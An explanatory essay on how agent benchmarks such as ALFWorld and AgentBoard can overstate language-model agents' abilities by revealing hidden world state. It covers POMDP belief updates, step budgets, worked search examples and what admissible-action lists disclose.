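# Why agent benchmarks that reveal the full state of the world can overstate what language-model agents can do

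## What an agent benchmark shows the agent

An agent benchmark tests how well a language model completes tasks in a simulated world, such as tidying a kitchen, buying a product from a web shop or correcting a spreadsheet. The model reads a description of its situation, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. A model running in this loop is called an agent. The benchmark's makers report the share of tasks the agent completed, and readers tend to take it as a sign of how well the agent would do in a real kitchen or office.

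How well a benchmark score indicates what an agent can do depends partly on what the agent could read during the task. A person looking for an egg in an unfamiliar kitchen has to open the fridge. In a simulated kitchen, the software already stores the egg's location, and the benchmark's designer chooses whether to give it to the agent.

### One task, from prompt to score

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) presents a text-based household benchmark that includes the task "put a clean egg in microwave". *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of nine kinds of agent task, uses this task as a worked example. The model receives a prompt with the rules of the household, the forms of command it may use (go to, open, take, put, clean, heat and a few more), a sample run from another task, the goal, and a record of the run so far. It replies with one line, such as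 "open fridge 1". The simulator opens the fridge and sends back a sentence listing the contents: an apple, an egg, a lettuce, a pan, a plate and a tomato. The next prompt adds both lines to the record.

Ma and colleagues divide this task into four subgoals: open the fridge, take the egg, clean it at the sink, and put it in the microwave. They give credit for partial progress, and a quarter of the total is for finding and opening the right fridge.

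The harness is the software that builds the prompt, keeps the record and carries out the commands. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes the harness that lets a model act from the one that runs and grades the tests, and points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and harness together. The harness affects what the agent sees. When the record outgrows the model's context (the amount of text it can take in at once), AgentBoard's harness keeps the most recent exchanges and drops the older ones. If the line about the egg is dropped, the agent has to find the egg again.

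The usual score is the success rate, which is the proportion of tasks the agent completes within a fixed number of actions, called the step budget. With a budget of 30, an agent that puts the egg in the microwave on its 31st action scores the same as one that does nothing. The grader normally checks the simulated world and ignores the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

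### State and observation

The state is everything that is true of the simulated world at one moment. For example, egg 1 is in fridge 1, the fridge is closed, the egg is dirty, the microwave is empty, and the agent is in the middle of the room. The observation is what the benchmark passes to the agent at that step. The egg does not appear in any observation until the fridge is open, although it has been part of the state from the start.

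The standard mathematical model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with the example of a robot navigating an office building where many corridors look alike. The parts of a POMDP apply directly to the kitchen as well.

| Part | Meaning | In the egg task |
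|---|---|---|
| States | Every way the world could be | A dirty egg in the closed fridge is one state; the same egg in a cabinet is another |
| Actions | What the agent can do | Go to the fridge, open it, take the egg, clean it at the sink |
| Transitions | How each action changes the state | "Open fridge 1" turns a closed fridge into an open one |
| Observations | What the agent may read, and how likely each reading is, given the action and the state it led to | After "open fridge 1", a list of the contents |
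| Goal | The states that count as success | A clean egg in the microwave |

Kaelbling and colleagues use a reward, a number the agent receives at each step, where Ma and colleagues use a goal. In the egg example, the two are equivalent if the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. In the 1998 paper, actions can also have random effects (a robot trying to turn may overshoot), while in AgentBoard an action in a given state always has the same effect.

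If the agent can read the full state, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. The agent may still be unsure what its actions will do, but it always knows the current state. In their survey of agent test worlds, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) write this condition as $\Omega = S$, meaning that the set of possible observations is the set of states.

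The model does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, which suits the egg task particularly well. Opening the fridge does both, and the agent uses a step of its budget to get the information.

### Belief, and why history matters

Kaelbling and colleagues consider having an agent respond only to its latest observation, but reject this because the agent would do the same thing in every place that looks the same. An agent standing at a bare countertop reads the same sentence whether or not it has already searched the fridge. The right next move is different in the two cases, so the agent needs its history to choose correctly.

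The tidy way to carry the past forward is a belief: a probability for each possible state, given everything seen so far. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, the agent replaces its old belief $b$ with a new one:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum uses the transition probabilities $T$ to compute how likely each state is after the action, given what the agent believed before it. The factor $O$ then weights each of these probabilities by how likely that state was to produce what the agent saw, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

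Suppose an agent initially assigns a probability of 0.6 to the egg being in the fridge, 0.3 to a cabinet and 0.1 to a drawer. It opens the fridge and reads a complete list of the contents, which doesn't include the egg. The probability for the fridge falls to 0, and the other two rise in proportion, to 0.75 and 0.25.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example in which the observations seem uninformative. Four squares lie in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three are blank and look identical. A move goes in the intended direction nine times in ten and in the opposite direction otherwise, and a move into an end wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts on one of the three blank squares, each equally likely. It moves east twice and sees a blank square both times. It now assigns a probability of 0.100 to being on the first square, 0.164 to the second and 0.736 to the last.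 The agent has learned a good deal about where it is, even though it saw the same thing after each move, because it remembers what it did.

A properly computed belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has it, nothing more about past actions or observations would help. Language-model agents seldom compute one. They get the raw record and have to work out its implications again at each step. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) identifies the computed belief as the missing component in current agents and claims that no amount of reasoning over raw text can recover it. That claim seems too strong, because the belief can be calculated from a complete record, given a starting belief and the rules of the world. Whether a given model does this calculation, or anything like it, is an empirical question.

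There is some evidence that models have performed badly when they could see only part of their environment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes initial tests in partly visible mazes. GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it already knew about, and neither more reasoning effort nor a copy of its earlier reasoning fixed these problems. GPT-5.1-Thinking, then a frontier model, avoided the walls but still backtracked needlessly and headed for known dead ends. In their written reasoning, both models focused on their current position and neglected past moves. The researchers responded by dropping partial observability from the study, so these informal tests show that the problem existed but not how common it was.

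In *ReAcTree*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried a more direct remedy. Their agent splits a household job into subgoals, and they gave it a small table of where it had last seen each movable object. The table held only what the agent had observed for itself, so it made nothing more of the simulated homes visible. With Qwen 2.5 72B, the share of goals achieved rose from 48% to 61%. A simpler agent gained less from the same table. Its share rose from 26% to 31% with Qwen and stayed at 33% with Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

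### Observability as a matter of degree

A designer could build the egg task in at least four ways, with the same kitchen, the same egg and the same goal.

*TaskGround* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a complete description of the scene for each of 400 household tasks. The description lists every room, container and object, including where each object is, such as egg 1 inside fridge 1. The agent then has to write out its whole sequence of actions. It doesn't need to search the rooms, but the tasks are still difficult because the description is long and mostly irrelevant, and the requests are indirect. In one, a grandmother mentions that rain is coming into the office and asks for her cup and the small table, and the agent has to infer that it should close the window. Tasks like these test interpretation and planning, but not the ability to find objects.

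If a benchmark lists only the visible objects in the current room, an egg in a closed fridge appears in no observation until the agent goes to the fridge and opens it. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) uses household problems with five rooms and three containers or surfaces in each. The researchers deliberately deleted every object's location, every container's location and all four connections between rooms from the description. They then allowed 20 planning attempts: one to start with and 19 because of the deleted information (15 for places the agent might have to inspect and four for the connections).

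Some benchmarks give the agent only a camera image, with no text naming the egg. The egg may be small in the picture or half hidden behind the lettuce, and the agent has to recognise it as well as reach it. EmbodiedBench, which Li, Jin and colleagues cite as an example, uses first-person images of simulated 3D scenes. *MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) isolates perception by removing the household and having models read handwritten digits through a series of glimpses, with limits on looking back. The ten models tested did very well with everything in view and clearly worse with glimpses, often because they stopped looking before they had seen the full sequence.

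**An image with an unreliable detector.** Here a separate program labels the objects in each image, and the agent reads the labels. Shridhar and colleagues used such a detector for the visual part of their benchmark. A detector can miss an egg or label a potato as one. The agent in the earlier example gave the fridge a probability of 0.6. If it opens the fridge and a reliable list includes no egg, that probability drops to 0. If the list comes from a detector that misses a visible egg one time in five but never reports one that isn't there, the probability drops only to about 0.23, slightly above the drawer's 0.19. The agent may then have reason to look in the fridge again before it tries the drawer.

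*Agent Design Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives two causes of partial observability. Many states can produce the same stimuli, as when a closed fridge looks the same whatever is inside, or the stimuli can be misleading, as when a detector is faulty. The two causes can occur together and to any degree. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) puts both into a single test world where researchers can adjust each one.

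Benchmarks can hide more than locations, and the three in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) hide different things. In ScienceWorld, a simulated school laboratory, the agent cannot see unexplored rooms, the insides of containers or the internal physical condition of a substance. In World of Workflows, an office system, a tool reports that an operation succeeded but doesn't show that business rules have changed other database tables. DiscoveryWorld hides the scientific rules themselves. It fits the textbook account poorly, because Kaelbling and colleagues assume an agent that already has a correct model of how its world behaves.

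### How benchmark authors came to treat the matter

Full observability has long been a convenient assumption because it keeps the reasoning tractable. Many early agent tests for language models also inherited it from the ordinary exam questions they reused. A mathematics problem, for example, contains everything needed to solve it.

Ma and colleagues objected to this in 2024 and made partial observability one of their criteria for choosing AgentBoard's tasks, arguing that a practical test should require an agent to explore. Of the six earlier benchmarks they compared, they judged that AgentBench, GAIA, API-Bank and ToolEval met this criterion and that LLM-Eval and MINT did not. A note explains that MINT drew mainly on conventional tests such as HumanEval (programming exercises) and GSM8K (school mathematics). AgentBoard describes its own tasks as "primarily" partially observable. The qualifier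 is probably needed because the collection includes Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle that planning researchers usually present with every block in view.

*A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025) defines observability as the extent to which an agent can access the true state, and sorts planning benchmarks by it. It classes PlanBench, which includes Blocksworld, as fully observable. It classes BabyAI as partially observable because the agent explores a grid of rooms and sees only what is in its field of view. The text games of TextWorld are also partially observable, as are household and web-navigation tasks. The 2026 survey by Li, Jin and colleagues uses the same two categories. It classes WebArena, a set of working websites, as partially observable because the agent sees only the current tab or part of a page.

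The 2025 survey defines observability as a matter of extent, but its classification has only two labels. Three of the four egg tasks above would get the label "partially observable", which doesn't distinguish an agent that must search fifteen places from one that only needs to look in the fridge.

AgentBoard's adaptation of ScienceWorld shows that two versions of a task can both be partially observable yet tell the agent different amounts. In one ScienceWorld task, the agent must freeze orange juice, and the original instructions leave it to discover where to go and what to use. Ma and colleagues adapted 36 of their 90 ScienceWorld tasks so that each would have a single set of subgoals, which let them measure progress consistently. Their orange-juice instructions tell the agent to work in the kitchen and list a metal pot, a freezer, a thermometer and a fridge as the usable equipment. They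 maintain that such changes leave the difficulty as it was, but this is hard to accept here, since the agent no longer has to find out which room to use. A success rate alone wouldn't show which version the agent was given, or how much the result depended on what it was told.

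## How revealing hidden information raises a score

When a designer reveals part of the state, the agent no longer has to find it out by searching, remembering what it has seen, inferring what it can't see, perceiving what is in front of it, or checking the side effects of its own actions. One revealed fact can remove the need for several of these. If every observation includes the line "egg 1 is in fridge 1", the agent doesn't have to open cabinets, keep track of the empty ones or recognise an egg in a picture.

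### Five kinds of work

Agents have to search for information in office and medical software, just as they have to search for objects in a kitchen. *Aegis* (2025), a study of how agents fail, describes a medical task in which the agent has to look up a patient's ID before it can request the patient's records. If the prompt included the ID, the agent could skip the first lookup. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, tested a similar hint in ALFWorld by naming a place that held the target object. Success rose from 91.8% to 99.3% for a model trained on the game, and from 18.7% to 36.6% for the same model without that training. The untrained model still failed most tasks with the hint, so it had problems other than searching.

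An agent also has to remember what it finds, including where it is. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* tested agents that write a formal description of a map and pass it to a separate planning program. One version, running on DeepSeek-Flash, relied only on facts it had read. An out-of-date location for the agent in this description, typically the room where it had started, accounted for 96% of its failed attempts when the researchers withheld the connections between rooms and 97% when they supplied them. Revealing the map removed the need to explore, but the model still had to keep track of its own position.

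Inference concerns things the agent has not observed. A driver who sees no car in the mirror can't conclude that the blind spot is empty. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* to explain why an agent needs to know what it is uncertain about. They compared two aids for agents to consult during a task. When an agent asked about an object it had not found, the first aid returned only that the object was unseen, while the second listed the places where it could still be. Agents running on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B did consistently better with the second aid, which suggests that a good record of past observations was not enough for them.

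However, the comparison doesn't completely isolate inference. The second aid's list drew on ALFWorld's rules about which containers can hold which objects, and even a perfect reasoner could not have worked out those rules from the record. The rules are privileged information, meaning facts from the simulator that an agent in the real setting could not have.

In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) studied perception using a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts. Each part has two positions, and whether it can move depends on the positions of the others. A robot arm moves whichever part the model names. OpenAI's o1, an older reasoning model, misjudged the result of 21.7% of its moves on average when it had to compare camera images, and 4.9% when it read an exact list of positions. The list removed nearly all of the perceptual work, but the model still had to infer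 which parts block which.

The last kind of work is checking what an action did. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from office software with two hidden rules. The first lowers a user's security clearance by one level if the user holds more than three assets. The second runs when a user's clearance changes, and removes any asset that now requires a higher level than the user has. An agent assigns two permitted assets to a user, and the tool reports success each time. But the first assignment has lowered the user's clearance, and assets the user already held now break the rules.

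Gupta and colleagues can also give the agent an audit log, which lists every changed database entry with its old and new values. In one example, a single operation produced 88 log entries across four tables. With the log, the agent doesn't have to look for side effects. It still has to predict them to avoid them, because the log appears after the changes and the rules stay hidden.

Sometimes an agent only needs to check whether its action worked. Chen and Chen made 30% of otherwise valid manipulations in ALFWorld fail, leaving the objects as they were. A scripted agent that ignored these failures dropped from 100% success to 33.6%. Adding a rule to repeat any action that got the reply "Nothing happens" brought it back to 100%, with fewer than two extra steps per task. Their best trained model repeated a failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. It still completed 87.3% of tasks, because it usually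 discovered the failure when its next action was impossible.

Hiding part of the state adds work for the agent only when the task depends on the hidden part. Gupta and colleagues argue that agents can complete most tasks in earlier office benchmarks using only what they observe, even though most of the database is hidden. If so, revealing the rest of the database would not help agents with those tasks.

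### The ideal agent

Extra information can't lower the best score an ideal agent could achieve, and may raise it. An agent with full information can ignore the extra information and use the strategy that works best with partial information.

*Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) gives the mathematical form of this argument. As before, $b$ is the agent's belief, here at the start of the task. Let $V_{\text{full}}(s)$ be the best expected score when the agent can see that the state is $s$ and can see every later state too. Let $V_{\text{partial}}(b)$ be the best expected score for an agent that has only its belief and the usual observations. Then:

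$$\sum_s b(s)\,V_{\text{full}}(s) \;\ge\; V_{\text{partial}}(b)$$

The left side is the average score with everything visible, weighted by how likely each starting state is. It is much easier to calculate than the right side, so planning researchers use it as a quick estimate, knowing that it can be too high but never too low. The score from a benchmark that reveals the full state is the same kind of estimate if readers use it to predict how well an agent will do when it has to find out the state for itself.

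The fully visible and partly hidden versions of a task can also require different behaviour. One test problem in the paper is a maze of 20 rooms, where a robot has four actions that move it and two that only check for walls. A robot that can see which room it is in never has a reason to check, so a high score in the fully visible maze would give no evidence about whether the robot can judge when to check.

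### Why a language model can do worse with more information

The inequality assumes an agent that can ignore information it doesn't need. A language model chooses its next action from all the text it is given, and *Belief-State Engine* points out that two records can support the same belief yet lead a model to different actions because their order or wording differs. Adding a full description of the state changes the text a great deal, even if most of the description is irrelevant to the task.

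Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) showed that longer input can by itself lower a model's accuracy, in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They inserted filler between the facts and the question in short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. With about 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the facts and question exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, which contains nothing to mislead a model.

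The size of the effect varied widely. On multiple-choice questions, adding 30,000 blank tokens lowered Claude 3.5's score by 67.6 percentage points and GPT-4o's by only 1.0, while Gemini's score on school mathematics rose by 6.2. These models are old, so the figures are a poor guide to how much a current model would lose. But *CORVUS* (2026), which deals with programming agents, warns that unnecessary, duplicate or out-of-date text can make a model less effective even when everything fits in its context. An agent that receives the full state at every step accumulates all three kinds of text, because its record fills with old descriptions in which the egg is still in the fridge.

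The lockbox is a different kind of exception, because o1 did no better with exact positions than with images. It solved the lockbox in 80% of trials within the 20-move limit in both cases, but it reached that rate within 11 moves with images and 15 with exact positions. This difference could be chance, since there were ten trials of each kind, or an image might contain clues about the mechanism that a list of positions lacks.

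Zenkri and Brock therefore ran a simulation without images. GPT-4o read the positions as text, and the researchers randomly reversed some of the reported results of its moves. The model solved the puzzle in 23.3% of trials when every report was accurate, and about 2.85 times as often when 40% were wrong. The false reports probably helped by interrupting the model's tendency to repeat the same sequence of moves. These loops were about 26% less common when 40% of the reports were wrong.

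This doesn't contradict the inequality, because an ideal agent with accurate reports could have broken the loop by making a few random moves. In the physical experiment, a scripted strategy modelled on human behaviour solved every trial using the exact positions, reaching the 80% mark within nine moves. The exact positions were useful, but o1 used them badly. A small difference between a model's scores with and without some information is therefore weak evidence that the information was unimportant.

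### Ten closed containers

A small example shows how much revealing information can help an agent, and how the step budget affects its benchmark score. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of ten closed containers. Checking a container takes one step to go to it and one to open it. Finishing the task takes three more steps, to pick up the object, carry it to its destination and put it down. An agent that knows the location checks one container and finishes in five steps.

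An agent that doesn't know the location can search the containers in order. If the object is in the $k$-th container, the agent needs $2k+3$ steps, which is 5 at best and 23 at worst. The average value of $k$ is 5.5, so the agent needs $2 \times 5.5 + 3 = 14$ steps on average. Changing the order wouldn't lower this average, because every container is equally likely to hold the object.

An agent that forgets which containers it has checked and picks one of the ten at random each time has a one in ten chance of success on every check. The probability that it has found the object after $n$ checks is therefore $1 - 0.9^n$. With no limit on steps, it would on average need ten checks and finish in 23 steps.

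With a budget of 20 steps, an agent must keep three for finishing, which leaves enough for eight checks. The ordered search succeeds if the object is in one of the first eight containers, or 80% of the time. The forgetful agent succeeds $1 - 0.9^8$ of the time, or 57%. A budget of 50 steps allows 23 checks. The ordered search needs at most ten, so it always succeeds, and the forgetful agent's success rate rises to 91%.

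| Step budget | Checks possible | Knows the location | Searches in order | Forgets and picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% | 27% |
| 20 | 8 | 100% | 80% | 57% |
| 30 | 13 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 50 | 23 | 100% | 100% | 91% |

The observability gap is an agent's score with the information revealed minus its score with the information hidden. With a budget of 20 steps, the gap is 20 percentage points for the ordered search and 43 for the forgetful agent, though even a perfect searcher would lose 20 of those 43 points. With a budget of 50 steps, the gap is zero for the ordered search and 9 points for the forgetful agent.

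Different agents can get the same score if the step limit is very high or very low. With 50 steps, the agent that knows the location and the one that searches in order both score 100%, although the second takes almost three times as many steps on average. With only 5 steps, the ordered and forgetful agents both score 10%, because neither has time for a second check and so memory doesn't matter.

Researchers choose different budgets for the same benchmark. On ALFWorld, Kumar and colleagues allowed 30 steps and Chen and Chen allowed 50. In the ten-container example, going from 30 to 50 steps would alone raise the forgetful agent's score from 75% to 91%.

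*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* tests a case much like the example. The task was to collect a coin from a known room in a nine-room building, and the researchers either supplied or withheld a map of the connections between rooms. They set the limit on attempts to the most a logical agent could need. A scripted search solved every problem either way, but it took an average of 4.09 steps with the map and 7.15 without. The language models that planned their own routes also solved nearly every problem without the map. Those that guessed at the missing connections averaged about two failed attempts per problem on the shortest routes and more than four on the longest. Similarly, in *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), a pair of household agents succeeded equally often with and without full information, but finished in 43% fewer steps with it.

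One remedy is to report success at every point in the budget, as Kumar and colleagues do. In the ten-container example, a graph of these results would show the informed agent reaching 100% at step 5. The ordered search would rise from 10% at step 5 to 100% at step 23, gaining 10 points every two steps. The difference would be visible however large the final budget was.

### Knowing where things are kept

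The example treats all ten containers as equally likely, which is the hardest case for a searcher. In a real kitchen, anyone looking for milk starts with the fridge. Suppose the agent's first choice is right 60% of the time, and the remaining 40% is spread evenly over the other nine containers. The average number of checks falls from 5.5 to 3, and the average number of steps falls from 14 to 9. With a budget of 20 steps, success rises from 80% to 91%. This cuts the observability gap from 20 points to 9, because the agent can often guess the location that the benchmark hides.

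When objects tend to be in the same kinds of places, finding them can be almost trivial. Chen and Chen wrote a script that searches places in an order based on how often each kind of object appeared in each kind of place in ALFWorld's training games. At each stop it checks only whether the target is there. The script solved all 134 test games set in unfamiliar rooms, in an average of 9.7 steps. To put a clean bowl in a cabinet, for example, it tried three cabinets, found a bowl in the third and finished on its tenth step. Chen and Chen note that object placements are similar across ALFWorld's scenes, and that a benchmark with less regular layouts would help such a script less.

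A language model can supply similar knowledge without a table of frequencies. In *O-STaR*, Menon, Chenchani and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rank the three most likely pieces of furniture for each object that a simulated robot had to find. They compared this robot with one that started with no preference, and both updated their estimates as they searched. Across 100 simulated homes, the ranking raised the success rate by 23.7 to 33.0 percentage points, depending on the difficulty of the home and the reliability of the robot's detector. In the easier homes with a perfect detector, the robot inspected 2.57 places per search, compared with 4.45 without the ranking. Opening a cabinet door took 90 of the 600 seconds available, so inspecting fewer places raised success as well as saving time.

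General knowledge is less reliable in any particular home. In three households from another dataset, the model's first choice was right for only 44.4%, 18.5% and 29.6% of objects before the robot had learned anything about the household. A robot that always followed the model's ranking found the object in 69.1% of searches. One that began with no preference but learned from its searches found it in 91.7%. People may also be better at the initial guess. *Break Out the Silverware* (2025) tested predictions of where unseen household items are stored and found that its best system did worse than people.

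The gap returns when objects are in unusual places. If the object in the ten-container example is never in the agent's first choice and is equally likely to be in any of the other nine, the search takes 15 steps on average and succeeds 78% of the time with a budget of 20, slightly worse than with no preference. Kumar and colleagues tried something similar in ALFWorld. They kept the same tasks and possible locations but made a few locations much more likely than the rest, without regard to common sense. The agents' performance fell, but it largely recovered when they could look up the new probabilities.

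The damage can be greater if a model relies too heavily on an expectation. In the coin task, the researchers gave some agents accurate statistics about the building, such as an 83% chance that one room lay west of another. The models treated the more likely connections almost as facts, and Gemini 3 Flash sometimes included a probable connection in its map after observing that it wasn't there. Chen and Chen found a similar reliance on a direct hint. When they gave their best agent a false location, it went there first in every game, and its success rate fell from 91.8% to 64.9%.

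Kumar and colleagues describe an ALFWorld task in which the agent had to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can. The egg was already in the garbage can. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the fridge, countertops, shelves, cabinets, drawers and stove burners until it ran out of steps. With access to privileged information, a list of places where the game could have put an egg, the same model tried the fridge, countertop and microwave, consulted the list again, looked in the garbage can and completed the task.

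## Checking what ALFWorld and similar household benchmarks reveal

Judging a score starts with listing everything the benchmark gives the agent, using the log of one complete run with the full prompt at every step. A general description of the benchmark isn't enough, because research groups run the same benchmark with different harnesses and so reveal different things. For each fact in the log, the evaluator can then ask how an agent in the real setting would get it, and what searching, remembering, inferring, perceiving or checking the agent was spared by being given it. The list also needs the facts that the task depends on but the log doesn't contain, because the agent still had to work those out.

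A benchmark can give things away through its goals and commands as well as its observations. A goal can use the simulator's own names for objects, and one command can stand for a dozen physical movements. ALFWorld does both, and it is useful to practise checking because many groups have published results on it with slightly different setups.

### From 3D rooms to text games

ALFWorld is built on ALFRED, an older set of household tasks in a 3D simulator. An agent in ALFRED sees camera images and acts in small steps, such as moving ahead, rotating, looking down and picking something up. Shridhar and colleagues rewrote each ALFRED scene as a set of logical facts. In their example, the player is at the microwave, a mug is in the microwave, and the microwave is closed and can be opened. TextWorld, a program that runs text adventure games, keeps these facts up to date. When the agent enters "open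 microwave", TextWorld replaces "closed" with "open" and fills in a template to write the sentence the agent reads. The templates determine how much of the state the agent sees.

The standard test has 134 tasks, all set in rooms that don't appear in the training games. In 24 of them the agent has to put an object somewhere. In another 75 it has to clean (31), heat (23) or cool (21) the object first. In the rest it has to put away two objects of the same kind (17) or examine an object under a lamp (18). Another 140 tasks are set in familiar rooms with the objects rearranged. ALFRED comes with step-by-step instructions written by people, but ALFWorld leaves these out and gives only the goal.

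Shridhar and colleagues wanted agents to learn in the text games, where training was about seven times faster than in the 3D simulator, and then act in 3D. Many later papers report only the text score.

### One episode, command by command

One of their sample episodes has the goal "put a clean cloth in bathtubbasin". The opening text puts the agent in the middle of a bathroom and names 17 places, including six drawers, a countertop, two sinks and a garbage can, but doesn't mention a cloth.

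| Command | What the agent learns |
|---|---|
| Go to drawer 5 | The drawer is closed |
| Open drawer 5 | It contains a candle |
| Close drawer 5 | Nothing new |
| Go to countertop 1 | It holds two cloths, a soap bottle and a candle |
| Take cloth 1 from countertop 1 | The agent now has the cloth |
| Go to sinkbasin 1 | The sink is empty |
| Clean cloth 1 with sinkbasin 1 | The cloth is clean |
| Go to bathtubbasin 1 | It holds a bar of soap |
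| Put cloth 1 in bathtubbasin 1 | The task is complete |

The agent never opens the other five drawers, and no observation mentions their contents. ALFWorld hides what is in a closed container until the agent goes there and opens it, so the agent has to search. People often mistakenly think that ALFWorld reveals the full state because its text comes straight from the simulator.

The mistake is easy to make because ALFWorld's text does reveal more than a camera would. *PRISM* (2026), which tests an agent that works from images, calls the text privileged information and says that it includes hidden items outside the agent's view. In its example, the text names objects missing from the matching image, where only a spray bottle is visible. The text lists everything on a surface as soon as the agent arrives, so the description is fair for objects that are behind something else or outside the frame,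 but not for objects in a closed drawer.

### The inventory

The table compares the text game with the 3D version that Shridhar and colleagues tested in 2020. In the 3D version, a detector labelled the objects in each image and a controller turned text commands into movements.

| What the agent needs to know or do | Text game | 3D version with a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Which places it could search | All named at the start | All named at the start |
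| What is in a closed container | Hidden until opened | Hidden until opened |
| What is on an open surface | Complete list on arrival | Detector's labels, with errors |
| How to cross the room | One command | One command, using a stored map |
| How to heat, cool or clean an object | One command | One command, which the controller breaks into smaller actions |
| Whether an action failed | "Nothing happens" | "Nothing happens" |
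| Which commands will work now | Listed in many setups | Not supplied |

The list of places saves the agent part of the search. A robot in an unfamiliar bathroom would have to discover that there are six drawers before it could decide to open one. The list also helps the agent write valid commands. Shridhar and colleagues found that keeping it in view throughout the task helped their agent name places correctly in new rooms.

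The 3D version also reveals the layout in advance. Its controller has a premade map of each room, with a good viewing position for every container, which Shridhar and colleagues call a strong assumption. Because neither agent has to explore the layout, comparing the text and 3D scores leaves out some of the difficulty of a real home.

ALFWorld's text gives each object an exact name, so the agent doesn't have to recognize objects by sight. It can't confuse cloth 1 with cloth 2 or mistake either for a towel. The goals use the same vocabulary, down to "bathtubbasin", so the agent doesn't have to work out which object a person means. When Shridhar and colleagues replaced these goals with ones that people had written, using words such as "chill" and "rag", success in the 3D version fell from 19% to 8% in familiar rooms and from 10% to 3% in new ones.

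The single commands for heating and cleaning skip several physical steps and sometimes ignore physical constraints. In an example from *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026), an agent holding an apple opens a microwave that has an egg inside. It then enters "heat apple 1 with microwave 1", and the game reports that the apple is hot. The agent didn't have to put the apple in, close the door or press a button. Success on this task shows that the agent knew to use the microwave, but not that it could operate one.

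### What an admissible-action list discloses

Many setups also give the agent a list of admissible actions, the commands that will work at the current step. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) and *Reading is not Reasoning* (2026) both include this list in every ALFWorld prompt and tell the model to choose its action from it.

In the bathroom episode, the list at the start would include "go to" for all 17 places. It would be the same wherever the cloth was, so it wouldn't help with the search. At a closed drawer, the list should include opening the drawer but not taking anything out, since that isn't possible until the drawer is open. Anyone auditing a setup should check this by printing the list at a closed container, because a single entry such as "take cloth 1 from drawer 5" would reveal the cloth's location.

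The list does reveal how to word each command and which actions are physically possible. Once the agent is at the sink with the cloth, "clean cloth 1 with sinkbasin 1" appears as an option, so the agent can recognise the right step without having to think of it. The list also helps the agent remember what it is holding and check whether an action worked. If putting the cloth down is an option, the agent must be holding it. If an attempt to pick up the cloth failed without an error message, picking it up would still be on the list.

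The list of valid commands gives the agent far fewer options to choose from. When Shridhar and colleagues instead filled in every command template with every object and place, some situations produced thousands of possible commands for a single step. They also trained their agent with the list, but it quickly overfitted, learning the training games without learning general rules such as which objects can be heated. It then completed no tasks in the 3D version. Their final agent wrote its commands word by word. According to ALFWorld's README, the list is available in the text version but not in the 3D version, so an agent that depends on it can't simply switch between them.

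Che and colleagues measured how much the list matters. They were studying a training method in which a model learns to predict what it will observe after each action, and they wanted to know whether it helped because the predictions were correct. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with the true observations as targets, another with observations from unrelated steps, and a third with rewards decided by a coin flip. They tested each copy with and without the list. Without it, the prompt gave only the general forms of commands, such as "take (object) from (receptacle)".

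| Model | Success with the list | Success without it | Steps with no valid action, with the list | Steps with no valid action, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.48% | 0.02% | 63% | 98% |
| Trained on true observations | 37.30% | 8.95% | 19% | 65% |
| Trained on mismatched observations | 34.55% | 14.52% | 14% | 50% |
| Trained on coin-flip rewards | 30.41% | 14.34% | 20% | 56% |

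With 64 attempts at each task, the untrained model solved 56.20% of tasks at least once when it had the list, but only 1.09% without it. The model trained on true observations ranked first of the three with the list and last without it, so a researcher who tested only with the list would have concluded that accurate predictions gave the best agent.

Some of the difference may come from the wording of the prompt. The version without the list includes an instruction to write "put" when placing an object. Zhang and colleagues print a complete run in which the agent writes "move toiletpaper 2 to drawer 1", and *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) also gives "move" as the ALFWorld command. If the game that Che and colleagues used accepted only "move", their prompt specified a command that didn't work. The untrained model's results fit this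 explanation, because without the list it succeeded only at examining an object under a lamp, the one type of task where the agent doesn't have to put anything down.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because the trained models completed placing tasks without the list. The untrained model also failed to produce a valid action on 98% of its steps. Most of those steps can't have been attempts to put something down, so it evidently had trouble with the other commands too.

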